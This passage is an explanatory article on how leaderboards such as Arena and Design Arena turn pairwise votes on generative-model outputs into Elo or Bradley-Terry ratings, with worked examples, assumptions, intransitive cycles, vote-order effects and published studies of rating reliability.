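# Elo ratings for generative models: what the scores assume, what they mean, and why rankings differ between uses

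## How does a vote between two outputs become a rating?

Generative models turn a written instruction, called a prompt, into an image, a video clip, a web page or other output. A prompt such as "a poster for a jazz festival" has no answer key, so finding out which model handles it best mostly means asking people to compare outputs. A public leaderboard collects thousands of these comparisons and uses them to calculate one rating per model, also called an "Elo score" or "Arena score", among other names.

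After OpenAI released two image models in September 2026, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst scored 1195 from 13,645 votes on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, and GPT Image 2.5 Flare scored 1189 from 13,000. Developers quote such ratings in product announcements. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) advertised a 79-point gain over the company's previous image model.

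The method comes largely from chess. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out how to estimate the strengths of chess players from a tournament in which some of them had not played each other. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model, now called the Bradley-Terry model, in 1952 while working on experiments that compare items two at a time. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, then designed the rating system that chess federations have used since the 1960s.

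Chatbots came next, when Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, published the first ratings from a site where anyone could vote, based on about 4,700 votes on nine models. The top model scored 1169 and the bottom one 858. The paper noted that the AI company Anthropic had already used Elo ratings in its own research. In 2024, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis opened a leaderboard for image models, based on more than 45,000 votes. In February 2026, *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues) described ratings from pairwise comparisons as standard practice for both visual models and chatbots.

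### Where people vote

Four venues illustrate the range for images, video and design, and they differ in who writes the prompts and who votes.

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the academic group LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena and shortened its name to Arena in early 2026. Visitors write their own prompts and vote on the results. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the first video votes came from a Discord server where members could also vote on results from other people's prompts, and only the author of a video prompt has been able to vote on its results since March 2026.

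Artificial Analysis writes the prompts itself. The public voted when it launched, but its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* now attributes the votes to "validated private evaluators", who compare one image per model for each prompt.

Design Arena, which the start-up Arcada Labs founded in 2025, concentrates on websites, interfaces and other design work. Its users write the prompts and vote on the outputs, and each prompt goes to four models. According to Design Arena's *Methodology*, the user first compares two of the outputs, then the other two. The user next compares the two winners, then the two losers, and finally the two models with one win each. Each prompt therefore yields five votes and a complete ranking of the four models.

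Some developers run their own arenas. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes AI Arena, which Alibaba built to test its Qwen-Image model against five commercial rivals. Alibaba's researchers selected about 5,000 prompts, invited more than 200 evaluators from various professions, and later opened the site to the public. Qwen-Image ranked third.

### One vote from start to finish

A visitor to Arena who wants a picture chooses image generation and types a prompt. The site draws two models, using a procedure called the pairing rule, and sends the prompt to both. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, each publicly available model usually has the same chance of being drawn, but new models and those near the top of the rankings have a higher chance.

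Two images then appear side by side without the models' names, and the visitor picks the better one or, if undecided, calls a tie or rejects both. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad" on the original chatbot site, and Alibaba's AI Arena has buttons for "both good" and "both bad". After the vote, the site reveals the names and draws new models for the next round. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count. The site also lets users choose the two models themselves, but those votes don't enter the public ranking.

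Visitors choose between two pictures instead of giving each a mark out of ten because, as Chiang and colleagues point out, it is difficult to hold many different people to one marking scheme. One voter may give a seven to a picture that another would give a five, but both can say which of two pictures they like better. TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the documentation of a leaderboard for synthetic speech, makes the same argument and explains that names are hidden because knowing which model produced the speech changes how people hear it.

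Arena discards votes from users who seem to choose arbitrarily, removes some of the frequently repeated prompts, and excludes sessions in which the user tried to get a model to identify itself. It also screens prompts for images. When it analysed its text-to-image prompts in early 2026, it filtered out about 15% as noise, including a request for a one-page résumé and several passages of random text. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes.

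### The Elo update

What remains is a long list of results of the form "A beat B". The classic way to turn it into ratings is to start every model at the same number, go through the list in order, and adjust two ratings after each vote. Write R_A and R_B for the current ratings of models A and B. The expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

which always lies between 0 and 1. If ties are left aside, it is the probability that A wins. Now let S be the actual result for A: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. The new rating of A is

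R_A + K(S − E)

and B loses whatever A gains, or gains whatever A loses. The constant K, known as the K-factor, sets how far a single vote can move a rating.

Suppose K is 32 and both models are rated 1500. The exponent is then zero, so E is 1/(1 + 1), or ½. If A wins, its rating rises by 32 × (1 − ½), or 16 points, to 1516, and B's falls to 1484. A tie would leave both ratings unchanged, because it counts as ½, which equals E.

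If A is rated 1600 and B 1500, the exponent is −100/400 and E is about 0.64, so A should win about 64 votes in 100. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points, and the ratings become 1611.5 and 1488.5. If B wins, A loses 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points, and the ratings become 1579.5 and 1520.5. An upset moves the ratings nearly twice as far as the expected result does. In a tie, A loses about 4.5 points, because a tie counts as 0.5 and A's expected score was 0.64.

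The ratings correct themselves because the higher-rated model gains less from a win than it loses from a defeat. Suppose A is rated 100 points above B. If A wins 64 votes in 100, its 64 small gains and 36 larger losses cancel out, and the gap stays at 100 points on average. If A wins more often, the gains outweigh the losses and the gap grows until the two balance.

A K-factor of 32 makes examples easy to read, but it is high for a leaderboard that collects thousands of votes. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces code from Chatbot Arena's notebook, which sets K to 4. With that value, the same upset would move each rating by only about 2.6 points.

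### Fitting all the votes at once

The Elo update gives an answer after every vote without ever looking back. The Bradley–Terry model takes the opposite route and looks for the set of strengths that best explains the whole list of results. It assigns each model a positive strength p and sets

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

so that a model with twice the strength of its opponent wins two votes out of three. This is the Elo formula in other clothes. Define the rating as 400 × log₁₀(p), the conversion that Design Arena publishes, and the fraction on the right turns into the expected score E from the previous section.

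To find the strengths, take any trial set of values and compute the probability of each result that actually occurred. The product of all these probabilities is the likelihood:

L = product over all votes of p_winner / (p_winner + p_loser)

Maximum likelihood estimation, the standard way to fit the model, finds the strengths that make L as large as possible. If there are only two models and A has won 64 of 100 votes, L is largest when A's predicted chance of winning is 0.64. The strengths are then in the ratio 64 to 36, and the ratings differ by 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points.

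With three models, the ratings may not match every result exactly. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, B beats C in 64 of 100, and A beats C in 70 of 100. The first two results alone would put A 200 points above C, which implies about 76 wins in 100 rather than 70. The best fit puts A about 83 points above B and B about 83 above C, so A is about 166 points above C. Those gaps imply about 62, 62 and 72 wins, compared with the actual 64, 64 and 70. None of the three predictions is exact, but A's predicted total of 134 wins in 200 votes equals its actual total. In a fit without further adjustments, the predicted and actual totals match for every model.

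Design Arena's program recalculates each model's strength from its total wins and the strengths of its opponents, and repeats this with the new values until they settle or it reaches 200 rounds. Arena's statisticians estimate the strengths with logistic regression, a routine technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote is one observation, and each model's strength is one coefficient.

A model that has won every vote so far has no finite best estimate of its strength, because a higher estimate always fits its record better. TTS Arena therefore pulls all ratings slightly towards the average, and the effect shrinks as votes accumulate.

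### Why leaderboards changed method

Chatbot Arena began with the Elo update and dropped it in December 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that announced the change, explains that chess results arrive from all over the world and players get better or worse, so a federation wants a rule that updates ratings game by game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS needed neither feature because it had every vote in one place and most of its models did not change.

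A large K in the Elo update made the ratings jump about, while a small K made strong new models climb too slowly. The ratings also depended on the order of the votes, because later votes counted for more. For a while, LMSYS dealt with this by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the results. The Bradley–Terry fit made the shuffling unnecessary, because its likelihood doesn't depend on the order of the votes.

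LMSYS found that the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same order of models. The change improved the estimate of uncertainty, because the earlier confidence intervals (the ranges of ratings compatible with the votes) had been too wide.

Because the rating method assumes that each model is fixed, LMSYS had to be stricter about what counted as one model. It had pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS could not tell at first whether users preferred the older version or whether the voters and their prompts had changed in between.

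The two methods are related through S − E, the quantity that drives the Elo update. For any one vote, the logarithm of the likelihood changes with A's strength (on a logarithmic scale) at a rate proportional to S − E. Each Elo update is therefore a small step towards a better fit to the latest vote, and K sets the size of the step. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, notes that ratings updated this way never converge, which is useful when a model changes, because the ratings can follow it, but a drawback when the model stays the same, because they never settle.

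Some leaderboards still update ratings after each vote. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes AI Arena in 2025 as running on the Elo algorithm. Arena, Artificial Analysis and Design Arena instead fit a Bradley–Terry model, and Artificial Analysis reports the result "on an Elo scale". So "Elo" on a leaderboard often refers to the scale of the numbers, and readers have to check the methodology page to learn how the operator computed them.

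### Ties and the zero point

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) objects that the basic Bradley–Terry model allows only two outcomes, although voters call ties often enough to matter. The usual fix is to count a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. LMSYS adopted it in 2023, and Evalica's *Bradley-Terry*, a ready-made function for fitting the model, also uses a tie weight of one half by default. This method loses information. A hundred ties between two models lead to the same rating gap as fifty wins each, even though the ties suggest that voters saw no difference and the split wins suggest that they saw one and disagreed about it. A comparison also has no natural place for the verdict that both outputs are bad. An operator can record that verdict as a tie or leave it out, but either way the rating doesn't reflect that both outputs were poor.

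Votes determine only the differences between ratings, not their overall level, because adding 500 points to every rating leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. Somebody therefore has to fix one point by convention, called the anchor. Chiang and colleagues set the strength of one model to zero before fitting. TTS Arena centres its ratings on 1500. Angelopoulos and colleagues report multiplying the fitted coefficients by 400 and adding 1000 to bring them into the range familiar from chess, a step they call "purely cosmetic". Under the Elo update, the starting value sets the level, because one model's gain is the other's loss and the average never changes.

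### What the calculation takes for granted

A Bradley–Terry rating is a general measure of a model's quality only under several assumptions. The Elo update relaxes just the second.

- Each model has a single strength, which applies to every prompt and every voter.
- That strength stays the same for as long as the votes accumulate.
- The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths, which guarantees transitivity: if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C.
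- The chance of winning rises with that difference along the particular curve in the formula for E.
- Votes are independent of one another, although Artificial Analysis concedes that votes by the same evaluator or on the same prompt may be correlated.
- Voters respond to how well an output answers the prompt, and nothing else about the presentation or the model's identity sways them.
- A tie carries the same information as half a win and half a loss.
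- Chains of comparisons connect all the models, so that two which have never met still have opponents in common, directly or at several removes.
- The prompts and voters behind the rating resemble the work and the audience that the reader has in mind.

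## Can one number describe how good a generative model is?

The central assumption of Elo ratings is that each model has a single level of strength, which determines its chances against every rival. This combines three increasingly demanding claims: the results are transitive, a single dimension explains them, and the chance of winning follows the logistic curve in the Elo formula.

Transitivity concerns only which model of each pair wins more often, not by how much. Leaderboards need at least this property because, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, Arena's method relies on it to rank models that have never been compared directly.

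Giving each model a single score requires more than transitive results. If win rates depend only on the scores, a higher-scoring model must do at least as well as a lower-scoring one against every opponent. Suppose A beats B in 51 votes out of 100, A beats C in 51, and B beats C in 90. These results are transitive, with the order A, B, C, but no set of scores fits them, because A ranks above B yet does far worse than B against C.

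The logistic curve then converts a distance on the line into a win rate. The older Thurstone–Mosteller model uses a curve based on the normal distribution. If A wins 64 votes in 100 against B, and B wins 64 in 100 against C, both curves predict that A wins 76 in 100 against C. If both of those win rates are 90 in 100 instead, the logistic curve predicts that A wins 98.8 in 100 against C, and the normal curve predicts 99.5. The choice between these two curves therefore matters little for closely matched models.

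A very different curve would matter more. If the better model won 60 votes in 100 no matter how far ahead it was, A would beat C 60 times in 100, but the logistic curve would predict 69. In *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, Yamasaki (2026) let the data determine the curve and reported better predictions for football, baseball and tennis. Those tests did not include votes on AI outputs.

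### A three-model cycle

Transitivity can fail even when every voter is consistent. Suppose people use models A, B and C for three equally common scenarios, and within each scenario all voters rank the models in the same order. The table shows the winner of each match.

| Scenario | Order | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Film | B, C, A | B | B | C |
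| Functional design | C, A, B | A | C | C |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two out of three scenarios, so the results form a cycle.

Suppose voters compare each pair of models 300 times, 100 times per scenario. A wins 200 votes against B and 100 against C, for a total of 300 out of 600. B and C also win 300 out of 600 each. Equal ratings match these totals, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models the same rating. It therefore predicts that each model wins half its votes against each opponent, when each actually wins two thirds against one and one third against the other.

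No other ratings would solve the problem. A model that wins two votes in three should be 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120 points, above its opponent. A would have to be 120 points above B, B 120 above C, and C 120 above A, which would put A 360 points above itself. More votes would only reduce the uncertainty around a three-way tie, although anyone working in a single scenario has an obvious best choice.

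This pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, has long been familiar in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to language models' choices, where cycles in a model's pooled answers can come from a mixture of orderings that are each consistent. The cycle among A, B and C also needs a fairly even mix of scenarios, because if art supplied more than half of the votes, the ordering for art would decide every match.

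Different measures of quality can produce cycles, just as different scenarios can. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) took language models' results on a test covering 57 subjects and treated each measure, such as accuracy, running time or output length, as a vote on which model was better. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. Because it tried every set of three measures and counted a subject if it found even one cycle, the result shows that cycles are easy to find, not that most comparisons are cyclic.

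### What the Elo update does with a cycle

Even when players beat each other in a cycle, the Elo update moves ratings toward a definite set of values. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, studied players with a fixed chance of beating each opponent and a fixed chance of meeting each one. They proved that if chains of matches connect all the players and the average rating is fixed, exactly one set of ratings makes every player's expected change from the next game zero. These ratings are also the maximum likelihood estimate, so the Elo update and the Bradley–Terry fit have the same target.

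The proof begins with ratings that are extremely far apart. The formula then predicts near-certain wins that don't happen often enough, so the average update pulls the ratings back. It therefore keeps any point in a large enough region of possible ratings inside that region. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the region contains a point that the average update leaves unchanged. There is only one such point, because two different sets of ratings never predict the same win totals for every player. With a fixed K-factor, the actual ratings keep moving around this point, and the paper does not establish whether they have a stable long-run distribution.

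A leaderboard will give its models orderly ratings whether or not a single scale can describe how they compare, so the ratings alone are not evidence that one scale is enough.

The paper's other main result is that the final ratings can depend on who plays whom. Each win rate implies a gap in points between two players. If a single scale fits all the players, these gaps add up along any chain, so the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If the gaps don't add up, at least two schedules of matches lead to different final ratings.

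In the three-model cycle, the leaderboard's operator could put any model first by choosing which pair to leave out, without changing anyone's preferences. If the leaderboard never pairs A with C, the remaining votes put A 120 points above B and B 120 above C, so A comes first. The ratings then predict that A would beat C in 80% of votes, when it would actually win 33%. Leaving out A against B puts B first, and leaving out B against C puts C first. Hamilton and colleagues use the same method in their proof, with schedules that leave only one path between any two players.

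They use "intransitivity" to cover more than cycles. In one of their simulations, three players choose only between rock and scissors. The first plays rock 75% of the time, the second 50% and the third 25%, and a coin flip settles draws. The first beats the second in 62.5% of games, and the second beats the third in 62.5%. From these rates, the logistic curve predicts that the first will beat the third in 73.5% of games, but the true figure is 75%. The ranking is clear, but the rating gaps implied by the win rates don't add up, so the schedule can still slightly affect the ratings.

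Hamilton and colleagues propose a measure to separate mild cases from serious ones. They split the implied gaps into a part that fits a single scale and a cyclic part that doesn't, add 1 to each, and divide the second result by the first. Values above 1 mean that the cyclic part dominates. The cycle among A, B and C scores about 2.7. Calculating the measure requires a good estimate of the win rate for every pair, and in the simulations it took more than 1,000 games per pair to get close to the true value.

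### How badly does Elo fit real results?

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of real results: chess, Go, Renju, Scrabble, tennis, the video games StarCraft and Hearthstone, and about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models.

They split each set of results in half at random. They used one half to calculate extra information about the players, then checked whether it improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other half. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the extra information would help only by chance. It helped significantly in all eight cases.

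For Chatbot Arena, the standard version of the test detected no misfit, but a version that looked for cyclic patterns did. The probability of so large an improvement in fit by chance was about 0.001. Another test that allowed for pairings that depend on earlier results also rejected the model. But with so many votes, a test can detect departures too small to matter in practice.

Tang and colleagues therefore also compared predictions. They used several rating systems to predict the result of each game beforehand, and scored the predicted probabilities by log loss, which penalises giving a low probability to what happened. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.693. In the table, "several numbers" is a generalisation of Elo that can represent cycles, and "pair by pair" keeps a separate win rate for every pair.

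| Data | Games or votes per player | Elo | Several numbers | Pair by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo does best in StarCraft and tennis, even though the tests reject its assumptions there. This is because a system's total error has two parts. One is the error that would remain if the system had used its best possible settings from the start. The other, called regret, is the extra error it makes while learning. Elo learns only one number per player, and its average regret is at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of players and T the number of games. That limit holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is false and players' strengths change.

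A rating system that uses more numbers than Elo can describe the results better but takes longer to learn them. Elo does better when data are sparse because regret, the loss incurred while learning, outweighs the benefit of a closer fit. As data accumulate, regret matters less and the richer system can do better, as it does in Hearthstone. In these experiments the change typically came at around 1,000 games per player.

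Elo did well on Chatbot Arena, where each model had thousands of votes, so sparse data can't explain the result. Even in hindsight, the best fit with several numbers per model was hardly better than the best fit with one, so the richer system had little to gain. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that Arena's image leaderboards have millions of votes across more than 50 models, or tens of thousands per model. With that much data, one number can work only if the votes lie close to a single scale.

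### When the order goes wrong

Rating methods that predict results well usually rank players well too, and prediction and ranking quality were strongly correlated in simulations by Tang and colleagues. But Elo can put players in the wrong order even when the results contain no cycle.

If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks players by their average win rate. That gives the right order whenever a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. The order can be wrong when the results are transitive only in the weaker sense. In the earlier example, A wins 51% of votes against B and 51% against C, while B wins 90% against C. A's average win rate is 51% and B's is about 70%, so B gets the higher rating even though A beats both B and C.

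An uneven schedule can distort ratings more. Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players, numbered from strongest to weakest, in which a better player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but they never meet. Player 3 plays only player 5 and wins 99% of the time, so it is rated about 800 points above player 5. Player 2 would also beat player 5 in 99% of games, but the two are compared only through their games against player 4. Player 2 beats player 4 in 70% of games and player 4 beats player 5 in 51%, so player 2 is rated only about 150 points above player 5. Player 3 is therefore rated about 640 points above player 2, even though it is the weaker player.

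More games don't correct the error. After 10,000 simulated games, the confidence intervals for players 2 and 3 were far apart and in the wrong order. A real leaderboard uses many more pairings, so a mistake of that size is unlikely, but narrow confidence intervals still don't guarantee the right order.

### Evidence from images and video

Researchers have published little on how well a single rating fits votes on images and video. The most direct evidence is in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026), which gives the win rates for every pair of eight image models on Arena, labelled A to H. The paper uses them to test a method for finding the best model.

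The results don't fit a single scale, because B beats D in 52% of votes, D beats C in 52%, and C beats B in 51%, which forms a cycle. The results for A, C and D form no cycle, but they don't fit a single scale either. A beats D in 63% of votes and D beats C in 52%, so on any single scale A should beat C in at least 63%, but it does so in 60%.

These departures are small. A Bradley–Terry fit that gives every pair equal weight reproduces all 28 win rates to within three percentage points. The cycle could also be due to chance. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even split takes about 2,400 votes, and 51% takes about 9,600, but the paper doesn't give the number of votes per pair. Model A beats every other model by at least 60 to 40, so its first place doesn't depend on transitivity. The uncertainty affects only B, C, D and E, which are nearly tied.

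Gharat and colleagues found another apparent cycle in a public set of votes on video models. AnimateDiff beat VideoCrafter2, which beat T2V-Turbo, but AnimateDiff did not beat T2V-Turbo. A companion set of votes on image models gave a complete ranking with no cycle. The analysis required only one vote per pair, so some of these results may rest on very few votes. In both sets, as in the Arena data, one model beat every other.

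Cycles can also appear among the outputs for a single prompt. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two panels of five professional designers compare graphic designs from four image models. The panels judged nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each. No individual designer's choices formed a cycle, but the panels' majority choices did on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Random rankings would produce cycles on about 21% of prompts. For photo-style images from another dataset, HPSv2, the rate was 6% in samples of the same size.

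Zhu and colleagues conclude that designers share a weak common order, with individual differences around it, and don't divide into groups with opposing tastes. With only 80 prompts, the cycle rate was clearly below chance for just four of the nine criteria, so the evidence is stronger for those four. The evidence also covers only comparisons between designs made for the same prompt. Even if designers agreed perfectly on every prompt, the models could still form a cycle across prompts if each was best at a different kind of work.

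### Is a wrong model still a useful summary?

Defenders of Elo usually argue that a rating only has to summarise how well a model does against the field, not describe every match correctly. On that view, A, B and C should tie, because each wins half of its votes. If all pairs meet equally often, ranking by Bradley–Terry rating gives the same order as ranking by average win rate, which is easy to understand and doesn't depend on transitivity.

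In the largest test of this defence, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that ratings underestimate the differences between related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 non-tied votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied that it would win 60.3%.

Across the data, when voters compared versions of the same model, the log-odds of the higher-rated one winning were 1.37 times what the ratings implied. This turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. This may be because related models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters judge them on the few details that differ, but the data can't establish whether that is the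 cause.

The defence holds up well for the overall order. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family relationships, scores changed by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8, and no two models from the same family swapped places. Statistical models that allow for cycles reduced the overall prediction error by at most about 0.02%. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* also reports highly correlated rankings from different statistical models, although some positions changed when the framework allowed chatbots' strengths to be correlated.

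The defence is weaker for individual matches, especially between a new version of a model and the old one, which is the comparison developers usually advertise. On votes that Bakshi and colleagues held out of the fit, the ratings still put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. In their simulations, about 260 direct votes between two related models were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points. Any number of votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 percentage points. Image and video models also come in families, but the study didn't cover them.

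All these tests use pooled votes, which can fit a single scale perfectly even when the rankings differ between scenarios. Suppose that art and functional design are equally common, and that every vote in art follows the ranking A, B, C while every vote in design follows the reverse, so that A always wins in art and always loses in design. Each pair's pooled votes then split evenly, so the three models get equal ratings, which correctly predict a 50% win rate for every pair in the pooled data.

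## Do the choice of opponents and the order of votes change the rating?

Even when the models and voters stay the same, the choice of opponents can change a rating under both the Elo update and a Bradley–Terry fit. The order of the votes affects ratings only under the Elo update.

### Four votes in two orders

Suppose models A and B both start at 1500, the K-factor is 32, and each model wins two of four votes. The table shows A's rating after each vote.

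| Winners, in order | Start | Vote 1 | Vote 2 | Vote 3 | Vote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 1500 | 1516.0 | 1530.5 | 1511.7 | 1494.7 |
| B, B, A, A | 1500 | 1484.0 | 1469.5 | 1488.3 | 1505.3 |

B gains whatever A loses, so A finishes about 11 points behind B in the first order and about 11 points ahead in the second. The model that wins last finishes with the higher rating because it has the lower rating by then, and beating a higher-rated model earns more points.

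A Bradley–Terry fit ignores the order, so with two wins each it puts the models level both times.

A smaller K-factor shrinks the problem. With K at 4, the final gap in this example is only about 0.2 points. But old votes still gradually lose influence. If two closely matched models meet only each other, a vote's effect on the gap halves after about 7 more votes when K is 32, and after about 60 when K is 4. With K at 32, the gap also keeps swinging around its proper value, with a standard deviation of roughly 75 points. These swings easily hide the 7-point lead that a model should have if it wins 51% of its votes.

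### Shuffling the votes

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 votes between two models, shuffled the same votes into as many as 10,000 different orders, and recalculated the ratings for each. When the better model won at least 60% of votes, a single order was enough for stable ratings. When it won only slightly more than half, the two ratings kept crossing and the weaker model could finish ahead, especially with a large K-factor. Averaging the ratings over about 100 orders made them stable.

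Human votes on language models' answers to 400 prompts showed the same pattern. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL in 64% of votes and kept its lead across settings. Dolly-v2-7b beat Dolly-v2-12b in only 51% of votes, and their ratings were volatile when computed from a single order of the votes.

Boubdir and colleagues advise averaging ratings over at least 100 orders of the votes. They also suggest a small K-factor for closely matched models and a larger one when there is a clear winner, although an operator rarely knows in advance which case applies. A K-factor can also be too small. In one simulation, A beat B in 75% of votes, B beat C in 51%, and A never met C. With K at 1, the average over 100 orders put C about 19 points above B. With K at 16, B was about 8 points above C. This is probably because B lost points to A quickly, while C lost points slowly and only through its matches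 with B. With K at 1, 1,000 votes per pair were too few for C's rating to fall below B's.

Averaging the ratings over shuffled vote orders removes the effect of order, but not the luck in the votes. If A's true chance of beating B is 51%, B will still win most of 1,000 votes about one time in four, and averaging over more orders won't correct the ranking.

### Elo, Bradley–Terry and Glicko on the same votes

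Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared several rating methods on two sets of votes. One had 244,978 Chatbot Arena votes on 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 votes per model. The other, SLAM, had 2,858 votes on 11 models, spread much more evenly, with between 501 and 529 votes per model. Besides Elo and Bradley–Terry, they tested Glicko, which extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is and making smaller changes as that uncertainty falls.

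In the table, "order kept" is how often the final ranking preserved the order when one model beat a second and the second beat a third. "Prediction" compares the predicted and actual numbers of wins in the quarter of the votes that the researchers had set aside, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | Order kept, Chatbot Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Chatbot Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
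| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The methods performed almost equally well on the even data but diverged on the uneven data, where the best method depended on the measure used. Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and Bradley–Terry for most others. They reject Elo, even though it predicted the Chatbot Arena votes best, because its results depended heavily on the K-factor and remained unstable after shuffling. Two separate averages, each over 10,000 vote orders, ranked the same pair of SLAM models in opposite ways. This goes against the advice that 100 orders are enough, but the two models may only have been almost tied.

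Bradley–Terry's weaker predictions are harder to explain. Daynauth and colleagues say that it overestimated dominant models such as GPT-4 Turbo, and compare this to a known problem with estimating the chances of rare events. But GPT-4 Turbo had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, so neither outcome was rare. The choice between Elo and Bradley–Terry had a limited effect on the overall order of the Chatbot Arena models, as the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94.

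Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, the university's account of the study, warns that Bradley–Terry can make a new model look stronger than it is when the model has had few comparisons. Lucky early wins can inflate a new model's rating under any method. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard can show this uncertainty with a wide confidence interval, but readers have to look at the interval as well as the rank.

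### Design Arena's correction

Design Arena's *Changelog* entry for 7 October 2025 reads "Oversight in Elo ranking system identified" and announces a change to the Bradley–Terry model. It doesn't explain what the oversight was or how far any model moved, so it is not evidence that the order of votes had distorted the ranking.

If the mistake already existed five days earlier, it could have affected which models stayed on the site, not just the displayed scores. Design Arena removed six models that day as bottom performers, including two of Amazon's Nova models and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B.

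Sequential updating has not disappeared from design leaderboards. The freelance platform Contra, for instance, updates its Elo ratings after every match.

### Why opponents should not matter, and why they do

A high win rate means less against weak opponents than against strong ones, and both rating methods are meant to allow for this. Suppose A is rated 1600 and can face either X, rated 1700, or Y, rated 1300. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, A wins 36% of votes against X and 85% against Y. Winning 36% against X puts A 100 points below X, and winning 85% against Y puts it 300 points above Y, so either record gives a rating of 1600. The choice of opponents then affects only how precise the rating is.

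Now suppose that A still wins 36% against X but only 75% against Y, perhaps because many prompts are so easy that even Y handles them well. No single rating for A fits both results, so the fitted rating falls between the two that would match each result, at a point that depends on how often A meets each opponent. With the ratings of X and Y held fixed, A's rating is as follows.

| Share of A's votes that are against Y | A's rating |
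|---|---|
| None | 1600 |
| Half | 1552 |
| Three quarters | 1522 |
| All | 1491 |

A's rating can differ by more than 100 points without any change in its chances against either opponent. Easy opponents lower A's rating here because A beats Y less often than the formula predicts. If A beat Y 95% of the time, easy opponents would raise its rating instead.

Hamilton and colleagues use this mechanism to prove that ratings depend on who plays whom when no single scale fits. They suggest that it also explains why ratings may never settle when a site chooses opponents by their current ratings, because each change in the ratings changes the schedule, which changes the ratings again.

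Real votes depart systematically from the Elo formula in at least one way. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between two versions of the same chatbot are more decisive than the ratings imply. A new version that is often compared with its predecessor therefore gains more rating points for the same improvement than one compared mostly with unrelated models.

The Elo update also handles weak opponents poorly when votes are few. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) rated 20 chatbots from 4,321 votes. Elo ratings averaged over 1,000 orderings of the votes put Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, while a maximum likelihood fit put Vicuna above Koala. The two models had beaten stronger models equally often, and Vicuna had lost less often to both stronger and weaker ones, but Koala had more wins over weak models. Liu and colleagues conclude that Elo gave those wins too much weight. A likely cause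 is that all models start with the same rating, so an early win over a weak model earns as many points as a win over an average one.

### Easy matches on GenAI-Arena

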